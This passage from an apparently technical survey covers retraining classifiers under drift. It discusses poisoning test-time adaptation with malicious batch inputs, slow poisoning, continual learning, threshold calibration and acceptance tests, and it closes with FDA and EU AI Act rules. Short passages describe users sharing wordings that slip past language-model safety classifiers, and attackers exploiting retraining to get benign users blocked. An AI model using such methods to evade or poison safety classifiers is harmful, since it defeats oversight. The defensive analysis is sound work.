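Test-time adaptation gives attackers a faster route, since the model changes with every batch of unlabelled inputs. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, added malicious images to batches of 200 to make the model give a chosen wrong label to one unaltered image in the same batch. This works because extreme images change the batch's means and variances, which affects the predictions for all the others. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, from the most to the least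 resistant of six adaptation methods.

| Image collection | 10 malicious images (5%) | 20 malicious images (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% |

In another test, the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible. For three of the methods on ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the other images from 43–48% to 70–79%. A fixed model would not have this weakness, because it classifies each image separately.

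The attacker in these tests knew the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Wu and colleagues accept that outsiders would find the attack harder. The attack mostly used the batch means and variances, which the system recalculates for every batch. An attack that changed the parameters could last longer, because later batches start from the altered model. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) considers an attacker who tries to degrade a model in this way while sending few enough inputs to avoid notice.

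### Why defenders still need fast updates

Spam filters and malware detectors need frequent updates because attackers keep changing their methods to get past them. This rules out the simplest protection, which is to update rarely. In the Android tests by Chen and colleagues, monthly updates cut the share of missed malware by more than half. AI companies have the same problem with safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests to language models, because users can share any wording that gets through.

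Frequent retraining doesn't have to increase false positives. In *ADAPT*'s comparison on the Drebin collection, monthly labels for the apps the model was least sure of, whether harmless or malicious, reduced both false positives and missed malware. Retraining only on recently caught attacks is riskier, because the new training data includes no harmless cases that resemble them.

Suppose a company catches 200 dangerous requests written as film scripts and quickly retrains its safety classifier on them. If the training set contains no harmless scripts, the classifier may learn to block all scripts. If it did, and 1% of a million harmless daily requests were scripts, it would wrongly block 10,000 requests a day. The company can reduce this risk by adding harmless scripts to the training set and measuring false positives on recent harmless requests before release. An attacker who knows the company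 retrains this way could write attacks in the style of a particular group of users to get those users' requests blocked.

### Limits on updates and their price

Limiting how far one update can move the threshold gives people time to notice an attack. If the threshold can move by only 0.005 a week, the attacker needs two weeks to push it from 0.98 to 0.99. But after the genuine shift in the running example, moving it from 0.90 to 0.97 would take 14 weeks, with hundreds of extra errors a day at first. Rather than block larger moves, the firm could require a person to approve them. It could also limit downward moves more strictly than upward ones, since delaying a reduction only adds reviews, while delaying an increase lets errors through.

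Limiting how much data can come from one source addresses the problem more directly, because it limits ν in Kloft and Laskov's formula. It works only if attackers can't pretend to be many sources. Even if no sender can supply more than 1% of the training cases, someone with 50 accounts can still supply half. The limit also means that when an honest customer who sends 10% of the mail introduces a new form, the model will learn that form more slowly.

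A trusted reference set consists of cases whose origin and labels the firm has checked, and which automatic updates can't replace. It is particularly useful against slow attacks. Suppose an attacker changes the share of documents scoring above 0.97 by 0.1 percentage points a day. Comparing each day's 10,000 documents with the previous day's will not reveal the change, because the difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points. After two months, the share is six points away from its level on a fixed reference day, far more than chance would explain. Legitimate drift would also set off this alarm, so someone has to find the cause and occasionally update the reference set. If the set still contains warranty claims labelled as complaints, the old model will score higher on it than a better one.

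For test-time adaptation, the means and variances from the original training data can serve as the trusted reference. Wu and colleagues mixed them with those of the current batch, giving the training values a weight of 0.6. On ImageNet-C, an attack with 20 malicious images succeeded 100% of the time against ordinary models, but only about 20% of the time when this mixing was combined with a model trained to resist manipulated images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only at higher weights. The researchers warn that an attacker with more images could still succeed.

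Kloft and Laskov analyse another safeguard, which stops updates and restores a safe earlier state if the detector flags too many genuine items. If the limit on these false alarms is 1% and an attacker supplies 5% of the data, the attacker can move the average by at most about 0.06*r*. But genuine drift also causes false alarms, and the safeguard would then restore an outdated model.

The firm could also wait before it trains on new data, so that complaints can arrive and clerks can look for unusual groups of letters. After the original shift, a week's delay in correcting the system would cause 2,800 extra errors. Waiting therefore makes more sense for retraining than for raising the threshold, which the firm can do at once and easily reverse. It would do little against an attack that has been growing slowly for months.

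### Abstaining when inputs may be planted

Another approach is to keep mistakes few even when some inputs are planted. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves on Yu and Blanchard's results for streams into which an attacker can insert any number of cases. The learner can answer yes, answer no, or abstain, and abstentions count against it only when the case is genuine.

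The basic method assumes that the learner knows the distribution of genuine cases:

1. The learner keeps every rule that could still be correct, given its mistakes so far.
2. It measures how much these rules could still disagree about genuine cases. The measure combines, for each number *k*, the probability that the remaining rules allow every possible combination of labels for *k* random genuine cases.
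3. For a new case, it calculates how much disagreement would remain if the answer were yes, and how much if it were no.
4. If both values are above three-quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave more disagreement.

A mistake always leaves the smaller of the two values, so it reduces the disagreement to three-quarters or less. The measure starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and can't fall below 1, which gives

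$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected needless abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}$$

Here *T* is the number of cases, β sets the balance between the two kinds of error, and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. If *d* is 10 and *T* and β are both one million, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions, no matter how many cases the attacker inserts.

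The learner rarely knows the distribution and can't safely estimate it from past cases. For example, an attacker could make the remaining disagreement look smaller than it is by sending many copies of a case whose answer is already known. Blanchard and colleagues therefore use a total that such copies can't dilute. If the attacker fixes all the planted cases in advance, mistakes and needless abstentions together grow like $\sqrt{dT}$, and for some classes of rules no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The earlier method's rate was $T^{3/4}$, ignoring other factors. With *d* = 10 and a million cases, the new bound allows about 21,500 mistakes, or 2.2%. Nearly the same guarantee holds if the learner sees no labels when it abstains.

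Like the earlier method, this one assumes that every label is correct and that nothing drifts, so it doesn't cover most of what happens to the document firm. If the attacker reacts to the learner's decisions, the bound for linear classifiers includes the term $p^5\ln^5 T$, where *p* is the number of features. For ten features and a million cases, this term is about 50 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing unless its unspecified constant is tiny. Calculating the disagreement among all possible rules would also be impractical for a neural network.

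The method also treats abstaining on a planted case as harmless. That suits one of the paper's examples, a processor that predicts the next step of a program and can wait when its confidence is low. At the document firm, every abstention creates a review, so an attacker who sends 5,000 strange letters a day can overwhelm the reviewers even if no document is misfiled. The firm would still need to limit how many letters from one sender can enter the review queue each day.

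## Comparison with standard continual learning

So far, an update has counted as good if the system then handles current cases well. Continual learning focuses instead on forgetting, which means that a model gets worse at old tasks as it trains on new ones, as often happens. In the standard set-up, a model trains on several tasks in sequence, such as judging the mood of film reviews and then spotting paraphrases, usually with little access to the earlier data. Researchers then test the final model on all the tasks.

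Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on task *j* after training on task *k*, and *K* for the number of tasks. Two common measures are

$$\text{backward transfer}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j<K}\bigl(a_{K,j}-a_{j,j}\bigr),\qquad \text{forgetting}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j<K}\Bigl(\max_{l<K}a_{l,j}-a_{K,j}\Bigr)$$

Suppose the document classifier files 96% of typed letters correctly after learning them, and 91% after further training on faxes. Backward transfer is then −5 percentage points, and forgetting is 5 percentage points. Forgetting is negative if later training improves accuracy on the old task.

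### Replay, distillation and penalties

The simplest remedy is replay. The operator stores some earlier examples and mixes them into the new training data, so the model is still trained on the old work. Replay needs storage, and it isn't possible if the firm must delete old letters for privacy reasons.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method by Li and Hoiem, needs no old examples. The old model first predicts probabilities for the new inputs. The new model then trains on the new labels, with an extra loss for departing from the old predictions, a technique called distillation:

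$$-\ln p_{\text{new}}(y|x)\;-\;\mu\sum_k p_{\text{old}}(k|x)\ln p_{\text{new}}(k|x)$$

The weight μ sets how much the old predictions count. For a warranty claim, the old model gives a probability of 0.992 to "complaints" and 0.002 to "repairs", but the new label is "repairs". With μ = 1, the probabilities that minimise the loss are halfway between the label and the old prediction, at 0.501 for repairs and 0.496 for complaints. The new model would classify warranty claims correctly, but its score of about 0.50 would send every one to reviewers. If μ were above 1.01, the model would classify them as complaints again.

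Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of parameter *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is the squared derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to that parameter, averaged over earlier data. With λ = 1, moving a parameter 0.1 away from its old value adds 0.25 to the loss if its importance is 50, and 0.0025 if its importance is 0.5.

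All of these methods assume that what the model learned earlier is still correct. For the document firm, this is true of order forms but not of warranty claims, so it wants the model to forget what it learned about those claims. Replay is the easiest method to adapt, because the firm can relabel the old warranty claims or remove them from the store. With EWC, the firm would have to recalculate the importance values, since each one combines the influence of all the old letters.

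### Differences from retraining after drift

| | Standard continual learning | Retraining on hard cases after drift |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The next task or dataset arrives | A drift alarm, an audit result or a schedule |
| Data | All the new task's training data, sometimes with stored old examples | Recent labelled cases, mainly those the model got wrong or was unsure of |
| What the method protects | Accuracy on earlier tasks | The error rate and coverage on current cases |
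| Treatment of confidence | Usually none | A new threshold, sometimes a new probability map |
| Measure of success | Average accuracy over all tasks, and forgetting | Errors on current or later cases |

Each approach leaves out something the other measures. Continual-learning benchmarks almost always score accuracy, so they can't show whether an old threshold still works. The studies of when to retrain by Dasari, by Rahman and Tabassum, and by Regol and colleagues scored models on current data and didn't report forgetting. Abbassi and colleagues, however, also tested their inspection models on the original data, and one had lost more than five points.

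Forgetting harms a deployed system only if the old cases come back. A classifier can safely forget faxes if the firm no longer accepts them, but it still has to handle the cases that come with a Christmas rush every year. An operator therefore needs to decide which old cases are still relevant before setting a limit on forgetting.

### Loss of coverage during sequential training

An old threshold can fail even when a model forgets little. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, trained five language models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of tasks. They chose conformal thresholds for 90% set coverage and kept them fixed as training continued. Across seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, the models lost on average 5.4 points of accuracy but 20.6 points of set coverage. In the most extreme case, coverage fell from 92% to 61%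 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level.

This happens because training changes all the probabilities, including many that don't affect the top answer. Suppose the correct answer's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in a case the model already got wrong. Accuracy doesn't change, but a set of all answers with a probability of at least 0.15 no longer contains the correct one.

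Standard continual-learning methods reduced forgetting much more than they reduced this loss. The table shows how many points the largest model lost on a sequence that mixed several kinds of shift.

| Training method | Accuracy lost | Set coverage lost with old cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| EWC | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| LwF | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Replay with a 5% buffer | 1.7 | 22.8 |

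Shihab and colleagues propose a simple remedy called calibration replay. The operator sets aside 200 labelled examples of each task and never trains on them. After every update, a program scores these examples with the new model and calculates a new cut-off for each task. In the same test, this cut the loss of coverage from 33.1 points to 1.8. A single cut-off for all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, because it guarantees coverage only on average over the tasks. Using only the latest task's examples left a loss of 12.8 points. The method needs to know which task each input belongs to. The stored labels must also still be correct, so it wouldn't work for the old warranty claims.

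The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The largest drop in coverage, from 87% to 34%, was on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The model initially got only 30% of MNLI cases right, about the same as guessing among three answers, so its accuracy had little room to fall. In that run, average coverage over the six tasks ended at about 93%, above the target, yet the paper reports an average final loss of 15 points for the same model and sequence. The paper also reports an accuracy loss for calibration replay of only 1.9 points in one table and 8 in another. A new cut-off can't change a model's accuracy, so the lower figure probably comes from combining calibration replay with another method.

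Still, the main point follows from how thresholds work, and an operator can easily check it by scoring the same labelled cases before and after an update. The repair is harder without labels. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) addresses the same gap in models that adapt to unlabelled inputs, and criticises an earlier correction for relying on unreliable estimates of how far the data have shifted.

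### SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) combines thresholds with protection against forgetting. It works with decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option on a fixed list, for example the departments that could handle a support request. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, three times each with different random seeds.

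The models first trained on four ordinary tasks, including news topics and yes-or-no questions. The team then tested them in ten shifted environments:

- three with new subject matter: banking requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets with 20 topics, and exam questions
- two in which some news topics had become much rarer than others
- one in which half the requests fitted none of the specific options
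- four with altered lists of options, where the team had reordered or reworded them, added a near-copy of one, or removed the correct answer.

**Monitoring.** One detector measures how far each input is from its nearest neighbours among earlier inputs. Another compares the frequencies of the predicted labels in the last 50 cases with their usual frequencies. When the whole stream changed to new subject matter, the distance detector raised an alarm in 97% to 98% of streams, after about a dozen cases. It and every detector that used confidence missed almost all changes in class frequencies. The label detector caught those changes in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10% respectively, above the intended 5%.

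**Thresholds.** A small regression estimates the risk of error from the probabilities, the number of options and a few other signals. The Learn then Test method certifies a threshold on this risk for each known regime, meaning each population of inputs with its own labelled sample. If an input resembles no known regime, or a detector has raised an alarm, the system uses the stricter of two certified thresholds. The table covers 27 tests per model (nine environments with three seeds each), with an error limit of 10%. It excludes the environment without correct answers.

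| Rule | Smaller model: coverage, error rate | Tests over the limit | Larger model: coverage, error rate | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, one certified threshold | 43%, 16.0% | 15 | 56%, 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned risk, one certified threshold | 38%, 6.4% | 5 | 56%, 4.8% | 3 |
| SHIFT-JEV, thresholds by regime | 33%, 5.2% | 4 | 60%, 6.2% | 6 |
| Prediction sets with a single answer | 54%, 24.5% | 14 | 74%, 12.1% | 9 |

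With the smaller model, the learned risk score made a large difference. Choosing the threshold by regime made almost no difference, because the stricter threshold was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest violations (three and two). Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they ask for a new test. The prediction sets did badly because set coverage only loosely limits the selective error rate.

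At a stricter limit of 5%, SHIFT-JEV had no violations, but only because it answered almost nothing. The calibration samples were too small to certify such a low error rate. In the environment without a correct option, where the system should always abstain, it did so on only about 40% of cases with either model.

**Updates.** When labelled cases from a new regime arrive, SHIFT-JEV follows these steps:

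1. It estimates how severe the shift is from the distances of the new inputs and the drop in accuracy.
2. It trains on 300 new cases plus about 90 stored ones. The store holds 60 examples per regime. Half are cases the model got right by the narrowest margins, and half are random.
3. During training, distillation protects the old answers on the stored examples. Another penalty limits changes in the model's outputs, and the program relaxes it when the shift is severe.
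4. It compares the half-trained and fully trained versions with the current model on 80 new cases kept out of training.
5. It accepts a version only if a sign test on those 80 cases gives *p* below 0.10 and accuracy on old cases falls by at most five points. If neither version passes, the current model stays in use.
6. It certifies a threshold for the regime on another 160 cases.

The narrow-margin examples have a different purpose from the hard cases in most drift-triggered retraining. The model already answers the narrow-margin examples correctly, but a small change could make those answers wrong, so these examples help protect old decisions.

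The team tested the updates on a stream separate from the ten environments. Its four stages were banking requests, a control stage with no shift, financial tweets, and the requests that often fitted no specific option. The table gives final accuracy averaged over the original tasks and the three new regimes.

| Method | Smaller model: accuracy | Forgetting | Larger model: accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
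| Further training only | 66.7% | 1.1 | 81.2% | −0.4 |
| EWC | 66.5% | −0.3 | 81.0% | −0.5 |
| Penalty for leaving the original model's outputs | 66.3% | −0.2 | 80.3% | −0.3 |
| Replay | 66.7% | 1.4 | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| LwF | 68.1% | −0.3 | 81.0% | −0.6 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 70.5% | −2.1 | 79.9% | −1.8 |

On the smaller model, SHIFT-JEV beat every other method with all three seeds. Most of the lead came from the banking requests, where it reached 54.7% against 42% to 46% for the others. On the larger model, it finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind them, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The acceptance rule rejected the update on financial tweets with all three seeds, so SHIFT-JEV stayed at about 66% there, while the methods that always update reached 69% to 73%.

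Removing or replacing parts of the method one at a time on the smaller model shows where the gain came from. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points without replay, 3.3 with a fixed penalty instead of one that depends on severity, 2.4 when all the stored examples were random, and only 1.2 without the acceptance rule. The rule's main benefit was to reject the useless update in the control stage, which it did with both models and every seed.

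Like a drift alarm, an earlier version of the rule responded only when accuracy fell. It never updated the model for the requests with many misfits, because accuracy on them hadn't fallen. The smaller model ended at 78% accuracy on those requests instead of 88%. An operator who updates a model only after an alarm can miss such improvements.

In a system with a confidence threshold, higher accuracy reduces the number of reviews only if the model also becomes reliable on some identifiable share of cases. In the one run where Saeed and colleagues checked the new thresholds, the smaller model's accuracy on banking requests had risen to 56%, but no threshold passed certification, so the system still abstained on all of them. On financial tweets, it answered five cases and got two wrong. On the original tasks, its error rate was 11.6%, above the 10% limit. Only the requests with many misfits clearly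 benefited. The system could now answer 44.5% of them, with an error rate of 4.5%.

### Testing an update before release

An acceptance test is the check that an updated model or threshold must pass before it replaces the one in use. The most efficient way to compare two models is to run both on the same held-out cases. Only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Each counts as a win for the new model if the new model is right, and as a loss if the old one is.

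If the models were equally good, each of these *n* cases would be as likely to be a win as a loss. The one-sided sign test calculates the chance of at least *w* wins:

$$p=\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{i=w}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

With 14 wins and 6 losses, the sum is 60,460 and $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, so *p* is 0.058. With 13 wins and 7 losses, *p* is 0.13. The limit in SHIFT-JEV is 0.10, so the update with 14 wins would pass and the one with 13 wouldn't.

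Updates with the same gain in accuracy can pass or fail depending on the number of losses. On the larger model, SHIFT-JEV accepted an update that raised accuracy by 7.5 points on 80 requests with many misfits, a net gain of six cases. The reported *p* of 0.016 is possible only with six wins and no losses. SHIFT-JEV rejected an update with an equally large gain on the tweets. For example, 11 wins and 5 losses would also give a net gain of six, but *p* would be 0.105.

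With a small test set, the firm will reject many good updates. Suppose a new model is truly better by five percentage points, winning on 15% of cases and losing on 10%. With 80 held-out cases, the two models' results will differ on about 20, and the new model has only a 25% chance of winning 14 or more of those. The firm would need roughly 450 cases for an 80% chance of accepting the update.

The firm can reduce labeling by running both models on a large batch of mail and having clerks label only the documents on which the models disagree. When the models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the document doesn't favor either one. If they disagree on 3% of 10,000 documents, clerks would label at most 300. This comparison shows which model is better, but it doesn't give either model's error rate.

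The firm should also give each model its own certified threshold and compare how many documents each can file within the error limit, because comparing accuracy is not enough when a system acts only if its confidence is above a threshold. For this comparison, the firm needs a labelled sample that it did not use to set either threshold.

An acceptance test normally also limits losses on old data. SHIFT-JEV allows a fall of five points, but before its first update it has only 40 old cases to test on, so the limit is a net loss of two cases. An update that turned 10% of old answers from right to wrong and corrected none would still pass about 22% of the time. A firm that cares about rare but important documents, such as legal claims, needs a separate sample of them, because a large loss on 1% of the mail barely changes the average.

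### Trial release and rollback

Some faults don't show up in tests on stored data, such as a new scanner format that the updated program can't read. To catch them, the firm can first run the new version on incoming mail without using its results, and then let it handle a random tenth of the mail. If the new version misfiles 7% of the documents it accepts instead of 2%, this trial causes 40 extra errors a day, compared with 400 if the new version handled all the mail. The tenth has to be random because the firm would learn little about the rest of the mail from a trial on easy documents.

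Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one does badly. The firm needs to keep the old model with its threshold, probability map and the reference data for its detectors. Restoring the old model with the new threshold could let through far more errors than before. The firm should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, for example seven errors in the clerk's daily sample of 150.

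After concept drift, the previous version may be no safer than the new one. The old document classifier would still send every warranty claim to complaints. In that case, people have to handle the affected documents until the firm has a model that works. (In SHIFT-JEV, "rollback" means discarding a candidate before release, so the experiments don't test a return from a live version.)

### Using the same test set repeatedly

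A sign test with a limit of 0.10 accepts a useless update at most 10% of the time. A firm that tested one useless update a month, each on new cases, would have up to a 72% chance of accepting at least one within a year. SHIFT-JEV tests two candidates per update, which raises the bound per update to 20%, as Saeed and colleagues point out.

Reusing the same cases makes matters worse, because the firm then selects models that were lucky on those cases. Suppose it tests 50 models on the same 400 documents, each model has a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are independent. The best of them will typically score about 93%. The firm will adopt that model and expect about three points more accuracy than it gets. To replace it, even a better model must then beat a score that was partly luck.

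People can also weaken the test without meaning to. If they look at which test documents the model got wrong and collect similar ones for training, the next model will do better on the test set than on other mail.

The best protection is a new random sample for each decision. The firm's daily audit already supplies one, and documents from past tests can go into the training data. If labels are too scarce, the firm can plan a fixed number of tests and divide the 10% among them. With 12 tests, each gets 0.83%, and an update would need to win 16 of 20 differing cases instead of 14. Strictly, dividing the 10% works only if earlier results don't influence later candidates, but in a running system they do, because each accepted model is the starting point for the next.

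Researchers have the same difficulty with benchmarks. Saeed and colleagues chose their acceptance rule after the previous one failed in earlier runs on the same benchmark. They repeated the experiments with larger test sets and, for the larger model, new seeds, but they already knew the problems in those stages, so a fair test of the design needs a new stream.

### Rules for systems that update themselves

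For medical devices in the United States, manufacturers normally need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let them obtain permission for planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. The agency issued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

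- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that plans can include both automatic and manual updates, for a single hospital or for all users. The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly, and changes outside it still need a new submission.

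An earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes in more detail what the agency looks for. Plans should contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The agency suggests clear limits on how far automatic updates can go, and it expects to review most changes to the plan. These are recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in another way.

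In the kidney example, a plan could allow the warning threshold to move between 25% and 35% whenever a new threshold passes a stated test on recent patients. Advance permission to retrain on hard cases would be much more difficult to get, because nobody knows beforehand what those cases will be or what the model will learn from them. The manufacturer would have to limit the inputs, the amount of change and the permitted loss for each group of patients.

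The European Union's AI Act addresses both feedback and planned changes in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. An example would be a lender that retrains its model only on applicants the model accepted.

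Under Article 43, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new check that the system meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment). For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. As in the United States, this rule favours updates within stated limits over open-ended retraining.

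These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.
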